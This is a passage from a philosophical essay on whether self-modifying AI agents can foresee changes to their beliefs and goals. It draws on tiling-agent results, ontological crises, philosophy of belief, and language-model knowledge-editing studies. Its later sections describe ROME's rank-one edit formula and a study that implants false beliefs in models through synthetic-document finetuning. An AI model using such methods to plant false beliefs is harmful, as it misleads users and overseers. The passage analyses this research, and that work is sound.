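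They also consider the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is better than carrying on unchanged. It faces the Löbian obstacle too, and a stranger difficulty. The machine can't rule out that its axioms are inconsistent. If they are, the unchanged machine might later accept a worthless proof in favour of any policy, and that policy might happen to be the best one. So the machine can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is.

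Later work has mostly tried to get around Löb's theorem by using probabilities. According to Demski and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that the theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, although he didn't show that agents reasoning this way would tile. But using probabilities isn't enough by itself. Fallenstein and Soares report that a probabilistic system that Paul Christiano and colleagues designed to avoid the obstacle falls into almost the same form of the procrastination paradox.

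Demski and colleagues prove their results for agents that maximise expected utility and follow updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to do what it would have wanted to commit itself to before it learned which situation it was in. They choose this theory because more familiar ones can give an agent a reason to edit itself. Suppose that a being who can predict the agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the being asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the being gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads. An agent that follows a familiar theory will refuse to pay once the coin has landed heads, because paying is then a pure loss. But before the toss, being the sort of agent that pays is worth

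0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45

so if such an agent sees the toss coming, it should rewrite its own way of deciding. Its utility function would survive this edit, but its policy of refusing would not. An updateless agent pays without needing to edit itself.

Demski and colleagues' most informative theorem concerns an updateless agent that chooses its actions one at a time. Under certain assumptions, no edit looks better to the agent than the best action without an edit. The agent doesn't have to know what it will do later, only that it will decide by the same rule, so the result respects the Vingean Principle to some extent. They acknowledge the theorem's weaknesses. Each edit can change the agent's response to only one observation. The agent must also know how good its later choice will be, or overestimate it, even if it doesn't know what it will choose. They compare this to knowing how good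 your next chess move will be before you know the move.

Two other assumptions matter more for Roden's argument. The first is that each edit comes with a list of the responses it will change and is certain to work. Demski and colleagues say that a more realistic treatment would derive this list from an understanding of what the edit does. The model of Everitt and colleagues had the same gap. The second assumption is that an edit is worth no more than behaving the same way without it. An edit that only made the agent think faster would not satisfy this. The theorem also shows only that an edit never looks strictly better, so the agent could still make one that looks equally good.

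*Understanding Trust* presents these proofs as sketches. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the assumption about later choices. If the agent's estimate of how good its later choice will be is wrong by at most ε, an edit can look better than leaving itself alone by at most ε. This doesn't show that the error will ever be small enough for the agent to leave itself alone. The argument in *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* fails if the agent explores, meaning that it sometimes tries actions it doesn't think are best in order to learn from them. An agent that reasons with probabilities can avoid Löb's theorem, but nobody has yet proved that a realistic agent, which learns, makes mistakes and gains from its edits, would keep its goals.

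### When the agent's picture of the world changes

All these results assume that the function in the file will keep scoring the same thing. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) examines what happens when it doesn't. De Blanc uses "ontology" to mean an agent's model of the world, including the objects and states in it. If programmers write a utility function in terms of one ontology and the agent then adopts a better one, the function may no longer be well defined. His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, but atoms are not basic objects in quantum physics, and the agent's new model may not refer to them.

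The same thing could happen to an agent that wants as many diamonds as possible. In a diamond, each carbon atom is bonded to four others, so its programmers might write

U(state) = the number of carbon atoms in the state's list of atoms that have bonds to four other carbon atoms

Suppose the agent then replaces its model with a quantum one whose states contain no list of atoms. Depending on how the programmers wrote the function, the program may stop with an error, which leaves the agent unable to compare outcomes. Or it may treat the missing list as an empty one, in which case every state scores zero and the agent doesn't care whether there are any diamonds. The file is unchanged in both cases. In the second case, the agent also still picks the action with the highest score, so a proof that it would go on maximising U was correct.

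The code could also come to stand for something else. Suppose the old model identified each atom's element by its number of protons, so 6 meant carbon. The new model still keeps a list of atoms as a convenient approximation, but it stores the number of electrons in the same place. A boron atom with an extra electron now counts as carbon, and a carbon atom missing one doesn't. The agent may go on making things that are mostly diamonds for a long time before anyone notices the difference.

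De Blanc proposes to translate the function. Let O₀ be the old ontology and O₁ the new one. He looks for a map φ that takes each state of O₁ to a probability distribution over the states of O₀. The new state then gets the average of the old scores:

new score of s′ = the sum, over all old states s, of φ(s | s′) × U(s)

For example, if φ matches a quantum state to a 1,000-atom piece of diamond with probability 0.9 and to a lump of graphite with probability 0.1, the state scores about 900.

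To choose φ, he also introduces a map in the opposite direction, which he calls φ⁻¹ although it may not be an exact inverse. The two maps should allow each model to simulate the other. Take a state in the new model, translate it into the old one, use the old model to predict what some action x will do, and translate the result back. This should come close to what the new model predicts directly:

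φ⁻¹ ∘ T₀ˣ ∘ φ ≈ T₁ˣ

where T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ are the two models' predictions for x. The same should hold in the other direction, and the models should also agree about what the agent will observe. De Blanc measures each mismatch by a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, adds up the mismatches, and searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the new ends with the old ends, the new second place with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle place about equally between the old second and third. The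 translated function gives the new right-hand end a score of 1 and every other place 0, as one would hope. Translating the new middle place to the old corridor and back returns the same place with a probability of only 28 per cent, although de Blanc says that translating there and back nearly recovers the original information.

The corridor example is easy because the goal concerned a place with an obvious counterpart. Suppose the goal had been to stand in the old third place. With the same φ, the new fourth place would score 1 and the new middle place about 0.5, so the agent would go to the fourth. That is right if the programmers wanted it one step from the right-hand end, but wrong if they wanted it two steps from the left-hand end, which is now the middle place. Both descriptions matched the same place in the old corridor, so the programmers didn't have to choose between them, and the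 file doesn't record which they meant. De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, but that structure doesn't determine which description is the right one.

Ordinary diamonds would probably translate well, because the old physics was roughly right about them. States that the old model never represented are harder to translate. φ has to match each new state with a distribution over the old ones, and the probabilities must add up to 1, so it can't leave a state without a counterpart. It will therefore treat the matter inside a neutron star as some arrangement of atoms. If the best fit contains many diamonds, the agent has a reason to make neutron stars.

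De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for a certain class of models, and the computation is impractical for large ones. His search also found several solutions that no small adjustment could improve. In a large model, the agent might never know whether it had found the best one. Two agents with identical files and the same new physics could end up with different goals if their searches started in different places.

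De Blanc also mentions that the problem can be avoided by defining the goal entirely in terms of what the agent perceives, because the set of possible perceptions stays the same when the model changes. He finds this unsatisfactory because programmers care about the world, and perceptions are only a proxy for it. An agent that cared only about its perceptions might be content with a film of healthy cows. Defining the goal this way also wouldn't help a hyperplastic agent much, because such an agent can replace its sensors, a case de Blanc leaves to others.

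### The same code in different surroundings

If Stephen Stich is right, an agent could lose a belief while keeping every bit of its code, even if it never revises its physics. In *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis*, Stich imagines a machine that makes atom-for-atom replicas of people. He believes, correctly, that he has tasted a Château d'Yquem 1962. His new replica would say the same, but it has never tasted any wine, so its belief is false. Stich assumes that a true belief and a false one can't be the same belief, which implies that he and his replica have different beliefs although they are physically alike.

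In another of his cases, he has himself frozen, spends a century or two in Iceland, and thaws in exactly the same physical state as before. He still believes that it is the twentieth century and that there are strawberry farms nearby. Those beliefs were true before and are false now, so on his premise they are not the beliefs he had. An agent that restores a saved record of itself is in much the same position.

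One might say instead that the thawed man has kept his belief and the world has changed. Stich concedes in an appendix that ordinary judgement doesn't settle such cases. If Jones and Smith each believe "I will win the next presidential election", it is as natural to say that they believe the same thing as to say that they don't. He therefore bases his premise on the theory that believing something means standing in a relation to an abstract object, such as a proposition, that represents the world as being a certain way.

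His last case, adapted from Hilary Putnam, is harder to explain away. On a distant planet, the lakes are filled with a compound, XYZ, that people call "water" but that isn't H₂O. In 1700 one of Stich's ancestors hears that lizards dissolve in water, and believes it. His exact double on the other planet hears the same words and believes them too. Only the double is right, because some of the lizards there do dissolve in XYZ. The two men don't seem to share a belief about one substance, since neither has encountered the other's.

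A critic could answer that replicas share an inner belief and differ only in how they relate to the world. Stich accepts that they share some inner state but doubts that it is a belief. If the state doesn't determine which person, place or substance it is about, it is neither true nor false and doesn't represent anything.

The earlier example of replacing a worn component with an exact duplicate still holds, because that agent keeps its history and stays where it is.

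Stich writes about beliefs, but a goal's content can depend on surroundings in the same way. If the diamond agent's file rewards it for the diamonds that *it* owns, and the agent installs that file in a new machine, the new machine will work for its own collection instead of the agent's. Programmers can prevent this by replacing "I" with a name and "here" with coordinates. The water case is harder to fix. If the file counts whatever the agent's scanner labels as diamond, and the agent moves to a planet with similar crystals made of something else, it may start to collect the wrong crystals without any change in its code.

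An agent that only wants to predict its own movements can ignore all this. Replicas that receive the same inputs behave alike, and Stich says that whether someone really remembers something or only seems to makes no difference to behaviour. He describes a widespread principle in psychology that explanations of behaviour should use only properties that a person shares with an exact replica. Such properties might supply the new idiom that Roden thinks hyperplastic agents would need, since whether an agent has them depends on nothing outside it. But an agent with goals cares about what its movements achieve, and the same movements can have different results. In Stich's example, the ancestor and his double both dip a lizard in the lake, but only one of the lizards dissolves.

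### Which losses a proof could exclude

Suppose the agent plans to give itself a faster planner. If its axioms are stronger than its successor's, or if its goal is of the "never" kind, it may be able to prove that the file will be intact, that the new planner will use it, and that nothing the successor does will be worse than the default by the file's standard. This would rule out the kind of accidental loss of an aim that Roden describes. It would also do so on his own terms, because the proof derives behavior from code without referring to desires. The agent would have to forgo any safe edits that it couldn't prove safe.

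The agent in Fallenstein and Soares has a definition of how much utility to expect from each action, which contains nearly everything it assumes about the world. If that definition is mistaken, the agent can approve a harmful edit on the basis of a valid proof. Fallenstein and Soares also include a probability that the boundary between the agent and the world breaks down, for example because someone interferes with the agent's hardware, so that it no longer simply observes and acts. The agent can take this possibility into account, but it can't prove that this won't happen.

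A proof about the code cannot rule out a change in what the code refers to. The agent might prove that a translation has the smallest possible mismatch by de Blanc's measure, but whether that translation preserves what the programmers cared about is not a mathematical question, as the old third place in the corridor shows. Moving an intact file to new surroundings can also change what it refers to.

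Finally, a proof covers only what the agent has written down. Its belief that milk sours in the heat and its intention to boycott the dairy may exist only in pathways that also do other things. The agent could write a program to replace those pathways and prove a great deal about the program. But it would first have to judge whether the program expresses the same belief and intention, and Davidson denied that a physical description could settle that.

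## Whether an agent that can change anything about itself has beliefs to lose

The discussion so far has assumed that a hyperplastic agent has beliefs and desires to keep track of. Some of the best-known accounts of belief give reason to doubt this, because they make having beliefs depend on whether others could make sense of you, or on taking part in a shared practice. If nobody could ever make sense of a hyperplastic agent, then on such accounts it would have no beliefs to predict.

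### Having beliefs and being interpretable

Davidson's reasons, as Roden sets them out, start from the idea that to believe something is to hold it true. Davidson thinks this requires grasping that one can be wrong, and so requires having the concept of belief. Having that concept means being able to credit others with true or false beliefs about the same things, which he thinks requires a shared language. We say that a dog knows its master is home. If the master is also the president of the bank, Davidson sees no way to settle whether the dog, which can't speak, knows that the president of the bank is home. In *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, Ellis says that perhaps the most central of Davidson's views on the mind is that thought emerges only in the context of communication and interpretation.

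Dennett asks for much less. He counts something as a believer if treating it as one makes its behaviour extensively predictable, so a frog that catches flies or a robot that runs mazes can qualify.

This is awkward for Roden, who takes his main premise from Davidson. His 2015 argument begins with an agent that has beliefs and ends with an agent that nobody can interpret. Let B mean that the agent has beliefs, and I that someone could interpret it as largely rational. Roden's argument needs B and not-I, but Davidson holds that

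B → I

These can't all be true of one agent at one time, but Roden could reply that they are true at different times. The agent might start as an ordinary believer with a stable design and become uninterpretable only once it edits itself very often. At some point it would stop having beliefs. If Davidson is right, the agent could foresee this, since it could know that constant redesign would make it uninterpretable even if it didn't know what would happen to any particular belief.

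If an agent edits itself only once a year, an observer might interpret it easily before and after the edit, and find different beliefs each time. Davidson and Dennett can both accept that the agent has beliefs throughout and that it failed to foresee the change. So their accounts remove the puzzle only for agents that change too fast for anyone to interpret, and Roden's argument about foresight was strongest for those same agents.

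### Belief as a place in a shared practice

Brandom thinks Dennett's account is incomplete because only a thinker can interpret. If the frog has beliefs only because an observer attributes them, and the observer has beliefs only because someone else attributes them, the explanation never reaches anyone who has beliefs in their own right. He therefore distinguishes creatures to which others merely attribute thoughts, such as parrots, from creatures that can assess reasons.

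For Brandom, the difference lies in taking part in a practice of giving and asking for reasons. A speaker who asserts that a thing is red is committed to its being coloured, and others may ask what entitles her to call it red. Everyone keeps score of everyone's commitments and entitlements, including their own. In Roden's example, someone who sees Spiderman climbing a building is entitled to claim that Spiderman is climbing it, but not that Peter Parker is, until she learns that they are the same man. Brandom's official account avoids the word "belief", which suggests something stored in the head, whereas he is describing a social status.

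On this view, Roden's agent is wrong to look for its intention in its brain. Suppose it has told its neighbours that it will stop buying from the cruel dairy. Cutting a pathway in its brain doesn't release it from that commitment, any more than forgetting a promise releases a person. The neighbours can still remind the agent of what it said and hold it to its word. But the edit may remove the agent's readiness to acknowledge the commitment, and that readiness determines where it buys its milk. To know what it will do, the agent therefore still has to predict the effects of the edit. A hyperplastic agent that had always lived alone would have no beliefs of this full-blown kind.

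Wolfendale, in *The Reformatting of Homo Sapiens*, builds on Brandom's view and offers an alternative to Roden's hyperplastic agents as a picture of what a very different thinker could be, though he doesn't discuss them and mentions Roden only in two footnotes. He thinks animal minds, including human ones, evolved to solve limited kinds of problem. People have a good practical sense of weight, for example, but it is tuned to the earth's gravity. The concept of mass applies more widely because rules of inference, which people maintain together, connect it with force and acceleration. Wolfendale concludes that the social system that turns human bodies into responsible agents could do the same for "entirely alien somatic forms", much as one protocol can run on different platforms.

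An agent that keeps replacing its body could find this encouraging, because it would remain a thinker as long as it could take part in the shared practice, and the rules of that practice are not stored in its brain alone. However, it would still need a body capable of taking part. Before each redesign, the agent would have to know whether the new design could still follow an argument or recognise a good objection.

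### An interpreter whom nobody explains

Roden denies that Brandom has found a condition every possible agent must meet. He objects that Brandom can't explain how a community comes to have one set of norms rather than another.

Norms can't simply be regularities in what people do. Saul Kripke's example is someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. Her past answers fit addition, but they fit another function equally well:

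x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise

Her record doesn't show which of the two rules she was following. We might look instead at how she is disposed to answer in cases she hasn't met. But people can be disposed to make mistakes, and Brandom objects that a theory identifying rules with dispositions can't count anything they are disposed to do as a mistake.

Brandom himself proposes that norms arise when creatures treat one another's actions as correct or incorrect. In the simplest cases, they punish some actions and let others pass. A ticket-taker makes a ticket an entitlement to enter by letting in people who have one. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi replies that this proposal runs into the same problem. She imagines Emma and John, who belong to a community that doesn't yet have language. John points at something and makes the sound "That's red", and Emma kicks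 him. The kick fits any number of rules that John might have broken. If Emma could judge which rule he broke, that would settle the question, but she would then already have the kind of thought that the theory was supposed to explain.

A defender of Brandom could say that the community follows whatever norms an ideal interpreter would find in its behaviour. Roden answers that this repeats Davidson's and Dennett's approach, and that being interpretable is "ill defined unless we have some conception of what is doing the interpreting". In *Promethean and Posthuman Freedom*, he raises the same objection to the philosopher Ray Brassier's view that free agents are those that can follow shared rules and put them into words.

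Roden concludes only that these theories are "unilluminating", not that they are false. This seems about right. Someone can know that nobody castles except in a game of chess without knowing how chess began. Similarly, Brandom may be right that belief requires a shared practice even if he can't explain how such practices started. But he has lost a reason to be confident that every possible agent must be a speaker. Roden wants to resist that claim, though resisting it doesn't show that a hyperplastic agent has beliefs.

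The objection also creates a problem for Roden. Davidson's case against psychophysical laws rests on what an interpreter has to assume about people, so if nobody can say what an interpreter is, that case becomes obscure too. Roden could rely on Sellars instead, but his objection also applies to views like Sellars's. He therefore needs the milder verdict that these theories are merely unilluminating, since an unilluminating theory can still supply a true premise.

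Other theories of what makes a thought be about something don't involve interpreters. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* contrasts interpretationism with two rivals, one based on conscious experience and the other on the causal information that a state carries. On a causal theory, a hyperplastic agent could have beliefs about the dairy even if nobody could interpret it. But if the theory reduces belief to something physical, the agent could in principle work out which beliefs an edit would leave it with, and Roden's argument would fail for a different reason. If experience can't be calculated from physics, a theory based on experience might suit Roden better, because the agent would then have beliefs that neither it nor anyone else could predict.

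### Agents that nobody could recognise

In his 2018 paper, Roden accepts that we couldn't interpret hyperplastic agents or even recognise them as agents. He asks whether we can think of such agents at all, and presents the difficulty as an argument between Scylla and Charybdis, the sea monsters of Greek myth. Scylla says that hyperplastics are agents although nobody can recognise them, so our criteria can't pick out every agent. Charybdis thinks it absurd for a concept to cover things that nobody could apply it to, and concludes that hyperplastics aren't agents.

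Roden thinks siding with Charybdis doesn't solve the problem. If only an unexplained interpreter can say what agency is, we can say only that agents are whatever our practices lead us to call agents. Those practices are a poor guide to what could exist after human beings have gone or changed beyond recognition.

Scylla's position is less absurd than Charybdis makes it sound. Bacteria were alive before anyone could recognise them as living, and would have been even if nobody had ever invented the microscope. We can say this because bacteria feed and reproduce, as familiar living things do. Scylla needs a similar link between the agents we know and those we could never recognise.

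Roden's best candidate for this link is functional autonomy, but he also questions the idea of self-maintenance on which it depends. Biological organisms maintain themselves by keeping things like their core temperature within limits, and he asks why a posthuman should have any fixed limits to maintain. If hyperplastics needn't maintain themselves in any recognisable sense, it is hard to say what would distinguish them from thunderstorms, which also change throughout and which nobody regards as agents. The difficulty is less serious for an agent that is only nearly hyperplastic, because it would still have something to maintain.

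In *Promethean and Posthuman Freedom*, Roden uses improvised music to give a more concrete picture of agency without rules. The pianist Herbie Hancock recalled playing a note with Miles Davis that he was certain was wrong until Davis's response made it feel right. Roden argues that Hancock can't have been following a rule he already knew, since the note would then have sounded right from the start. He also thinks that an improviser can't fully represent an act before performing it, and that an all-knowing being couldn't improvise at all.

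Perhaps a hyperplastic agent could live like this, acting well from moment to moment without forecasting what it will believe. But Hancock still had the same trained hands and the same piano after the note, so the comparison helps us imagine an agent that doesn't know what it will do next more than one that doesn't know what it will be.

### The view that there were never any beliefs

Eliminativists would say that some arrangement of parts kept the agent with the milk memories away from the dairy, and that the edit changed this arrangement. If they are right that folk psychology was never a true description of anyone, the agent never had an intention about the dairy, and the edit removed no belief or intention.

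R. Scott Bakker's thriller *Neuropath* dramatises this idea. Its characters speak of a "semantic apocalypse", which Roden explains as the point at which science, having removed meaning from the rest of nature, removes persons as well. The book's rogue neuroscientist, Neil Cassidy, uses his technology on his own brain, and Roden has called him a "beta test" hyperplastic. Elsewhere, in a passage Roden quotes, Bakker suggests why people would find it hard to notice that they were wrong about themselves. He objects to describing our ignorance of our own minds as darkness, because someone in the dark can tell that they can't see, whereas people had no sign that they were missing anything.

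Roden's argument gives eliminativists little support, since it concerns only whether talk about beliefs is useful. Eliminativism doesn't help Roden much either, because if there are no beliefs, nobody needs to infer them from physics to predict the agent, even though nobody can. The agent could, in principle, use physics to work out where its body will go and what its hands will do.

The agent might still have trouble saying what it wanted to predict. It wanted to stop buying from the cruel dairy, but whether handing over metal or paper counts as buying depends on what the people involved mean by it. An eliminativist would have to restate the agent's aim without referring to what anyone means, and then explain in what sense the agent still cares about it. Until someone does this, eliminativism leaves the agent unable to state its aim and no better able to pursue it.

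### What a self-editing agent has to hold fixed

Whichever account of belief is right, Roden's definition limits how much a hyperplastic agent can change, because it must remain an agent that can edit any part of itself. Roden writes that such agents would have no lasting structure "beyond the bare fact of hyperplasticity itself", but even that requires quite a lot of the agent. Since keeping this power is on its Agenda, the agent must be able to tell beforehand whether an edit will preserve the power.

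Physics may be enough to show that the edited system will still have tools that reach every part of it. But to edit itself deliberately, the agent also needs information about its present structure, some specification of the structure it is aiming for, and a way to get from one to the other. Without these, its changes would be more like undirected physical changes, such as rusting.

To plan to stay hyperplastic, an agent must also foresee that it will still be an agent. If being an agent means acting on beliefs and desires, then on Roden's premises it can't foresee this. If being an agent requires only functional autonomy, it may be able to foresee this from a physical description. Roden needs this weaker definition, and he uses it in 2018. But under that definition, being hyperplastic doesn't imply having any beliefs.

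None of this means that some part of the agent must stay the same forever. The following two claims are different:

at every time, there is some part that can do the editing

there is some part that can do the editing at every time

An agent that edits itself needs some part to do each edit, but it doesn't have to be the same part every time, just as a ship's crew can keep watch all night by taking shifts. The agent can use one part to rebuild another, then use the rebuilt part to replace the first. But it can't freely rewrite a part while that part is doing the editing.

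Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, generalises this into the principle that something has to stay unmodified during any modification, or there is no definite thing that has been modified. Perrier calls the unmodified part a "supplement", a term from the philosopher Jacques Derrida, and gives the example of John von Neumann's self-reproducing machine, which doesn't rewrite its own description while copying it. For ordinary software the supplement can lie outside the program, for example in records of each version. The problem arises when a system can also edit what it would use to recognise itself.

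Perrier's model represents the state of a system as a list of numbers and uses three operations. U is the edit. D labels the parts of the system so that it can tell them apart, and R uses those labels to produce a description of the system. Two operations commute if their order makes no difference. If labelling and then editing gives the same result as editing and then labelling, the edit has left the labelled distinctions intact:

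UD = DU

Self-modification is "weak" if all three operations preserve some division of the system that can serve as its criterion of identity, and "strong" if the edit disturbs every part that D picks out. Perrier assigns strongly self-modifying systems whose self-descriptions depend on those labels to "class A", and argues that this class would include a superintelligence able to change anything about itself. Its identity would then depend on what an observer chose to treat as fixed, which the next edit might also change.

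A small example shows how this works. Take a system with four parts. Let D multiply the contents of the parts by 1, 2, 3 and 4 respectively, and let R be the same as D. The edit U swaps the contents of the first two parts, and also those of the last two. Starting from (1, 0, 0, 0), we get

label, then edit: (1, 0, 0, 0) → (0, 1, 0, 0)

edit, then label: (0, 1, 0, 0) → (0, 2, 0, 0)

The results differ, so the old description, carried through the edit, no longer matches the one the edited system would produce. Perrier compares this with the liar paradox, in which a sentence asserts its own falsehood. But here the two descriptions can differ without contradiction, because the edit changed the system they describe.

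More importantly for Roden's question, anyone who knows U and R can calculate both results before making the edit, so the fact that U and R don't commute doesn't mean an agent can't foresee the outcome. Perrier's argument is about whether the later system counts as the same one, and an agent could be unsure about that while knowing exactly what the later system would be like.

The example also shows that a class A system can keep something fixed. The edit disturbs every part but never moves anything between the first pair and the second. If the first pair holds the agent's memories and the second its aims, the boundary between them survives. All three operations preserve it, so it meets Perrier's condition for an identity that doesn't depend on anyone's choice. Perrier says no such structure is available "in general", which allows for exceptions like this one. But Perrier then concludes,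 without exception, that class A systems lack this kind of identity.

According to Perrier, existing systems don't reach class A. Promptbreeder, for example, rewrites the prompts it uses to generate and evaluate further prompts. The Darwin Gödel Machine changes its policies together with the framework that selects among them. Other parts of both systems stay fixed.

If a hyperplastic agent kept its powers through thousands of edits, an observer might predict that it would repair a broken editing tool, by supposing that it wants to keep the tool and has noticed the damage. If enough such predictions came true, the agent would pass Dennett's test, much as the frog does, and would have at least a few beliefs and desires. It could expect many of its edits to preserve these, because it would choose edits that left it able to go on editing. It would have no such reason to expect its belief that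 milk turns sour in the heat or its intention about the dairy to survive, since it could lose both and still edit itself as well as before.

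## What happens to other beliefs when one belief in a language model is edited

Nobody has built a hyperplastic agent, but people can already change a language model as finely as they like and see what happens to something like its beliefs. A language model is a program that continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its predictions depend on its parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers set during training. Researchers can change any of these numbers, ask the model the same questions before and after, and then restore the old numbers.

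Philosophers disagree about whether a language model believes anything. Davidson thinks a believer must grasp that it can be wrong, and Brandom thinks it must be able to answer for what it asserts. It is unclear whether a model does either. Dennett's test of predictability is easier to pass, but a model may fail even that, because it may be playing a role or give different answers in different contexts. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises both worries. Here, a model's belief is just a stable pattern of answers and inferences. A model believes that the Space Needle is in Seattle if it gives that answer however the question is worded, and uses it in inferences that depend on it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, similarly use "believes" to mean "behaves as if it does". This definition is enough for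 Roden's question, which is whether anyone could use beliefs to predict what an edited agent will do.

### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

Knowledge editing changes a particular fact in a trained model without retraining the model from scratch. A well-known early method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*.

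The models that Meng and colleagues edited process text in a stack of layers. Each layer adds to a list of numbers that the model keeps for every word. Part of the layer's computation ends by multiplying by a matrix W, which Meng and colleagues treat as a memory. If a list of numbers k (the key) represents the Space Needle, then Wk (the value) represents the information the model retrieves about it.

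Researchers first used a procedure called causal tracing to find the layers that matter most. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model predicted "Seattle". They then scrambled the numbers representing "Space Needle", which hid the subject of the sentence, and ran the model again while restoring the original numbers at a single place. If the probability of "Seattle" recovered, that place carried the information. The middle layers had a strong effect at the last word of the subject's name.

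To make the model believe that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME takes three steps.

1. It finds the key k\* by running the model on short texts that end in "Space Needle" and averaging the results.
2. It searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris". The search penalises any change in how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the thing stays a landmark.
3. It changes W so that the key k\* now returns the value v\*.

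The formula for the third step is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here Ŵ is the new matrix and C summarises how keys vary in ordinary text, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*), which is v\*, as intended. The change has "rank one" because it is one column of numbers multiplied by one row. A rank-one change leaves a recognisable trace, which *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses to identify the edited layer.

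The same formula gives the effect on any other key k:

Ŵk = Wk + s(v\* − Wk\*), where s = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Suppose, for simplicity, that each key has only two numbers and C makes no difference. If the Space Needle's key is (1, 0) and another tower's key is (0.6, 0.8), then s = 0.6, so the other tower gets 60 per cent of the push towards Paris. A tower with the key (0, 1) gets none.

So the immediate physical effect of the edit can be predicted exactly. Whether the edited model places the other tower in Paris depends on what the later layers do with the altered numbers, but anyone can find out by running a copy and asking it, which takes little compute. Foresight is therefore easy for any single question, but much harder for all the questions that nobody has thought to ask.

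Meng and colleagues tested 7,500 edits on the language model GPT-2 XL. The new answer became more probable than the old one in practically every case, and in 96 per cent of reworded questions. For similar subjects that should have kept their old answer, that answer remained more probable than the new one 75 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent before the edit. After an edit that changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and was known for inventing the first vaccine. The edit had changed what the model wrote about related matters, though it hadn't mentioned vaccines. Yet edits work in only one direction. Teaching the model that the Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle doesn't teach it that the iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle, so changing both takes two edits.

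### Consequences that don't follow, and losses that do

Someone who learns that Prince had another brother should change many of her other beliefs and keep many as they were. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edited models do the same. One edit gives Prince a sibling called Nicholas Carminowe. The model should then also give Prince as Carminowe's sibling, and Carminowe as a sibling of "Prince Roger Nelson". It should be able to name the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. It should still list Tyka Nelson as Prince's sibling and name the same mother as before.

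They tried ROME and two other methods on thousands of edits, counting only edits that had succeeded and questions that the model could answer beforehand. Average accuracy was between 38 and 66 per cent. The results most relevant to Roden are for facts that should have stayed the same, such as the name of Prince's mother. After ROME edited one fact about a subject, GPT-2 XL got only about 38 per cent of the other facts tested about that subject right, though it had known them all before. Roden's agent loses its intention about the dairy in much the same way.

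Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures of ROME in each of three models. In about a quarter of them or fewer, the model kept its old answer, which would suggest that the edit had not spread far enough. In the rest, it either declined to answer or gave a new wrong answer.

Putting a sentence such as "Imagine that the mother of Prince had been ..." before the question worked better than editing the parameters. In LLaMA, it beat ROME by 29 percentage points on average. The model could evidently draw many of the right conclusions from a new fact, but it often didn't draw them after the fact was changed in the matrix.

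One difficulty is that an edit doesn't by itself determine what else ought to change. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an edit that moves Rome from Italy to France. The Colosseum must then be in France too. They also expect the language spoken in Rome to change, but that depends on when and how Rome became French. Davidson's holism would lead one to expect this, because what follows from a belief depends on which other beliefs one holds fixed.

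### Knowing where a fact is and knowing where to edit it

Roden's agent removes its milk memories by first finding the pathways behind them. Meng and colleagues reasoned similarly when they used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this reasoning in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They traced 652 facts that the 28-layer model GPT-J gets right, and compared each result with how well ROME could change that fact at various layers.

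The tracing results were of little use in predicting how well an edit would work. At layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits in this model, the correlation between how strongly tracing pointed to the layer and how well the edit worked was −0.13. For most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent. ROME worked well at layer 6 even for facts that tracing located elsewhere. Tracing also helped little when the aim was to erase a fact instead of replacing it, which is closer to what the agent with the milk memories wants.

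Hase and colleagues suggest that information builds up gradually across layers, so an edit in one layer can override what the model has stored in another. Many layers could hold a given fact, and some of them happen to hold it. They allow that tracing may correctly show where information passes through the model, and their experiments covered only short English statements of fact and fairly small models. But the result counts against the assumption that an agent knows what to cut once it has found the pathways active in a memory. The agent could still find out by trying various cuts on a copy.

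### Implanting a belief with forty thousand documents

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared three ways to make a model believe something false. The first two were prompting, which places a persuasive text before the conversation, and AlphaEdit, a later relative of ROME. The third was synthetic document finetuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller set of text than it was first trained on. For this text, they mixed 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents, which another model had written as though the false claim were true, with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

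The study used 24 false claims that varied in plausibility. Some were about events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS in January 2025. Some were false versions of earlier events. Others were technical errors, either subtle, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air, or blatant, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

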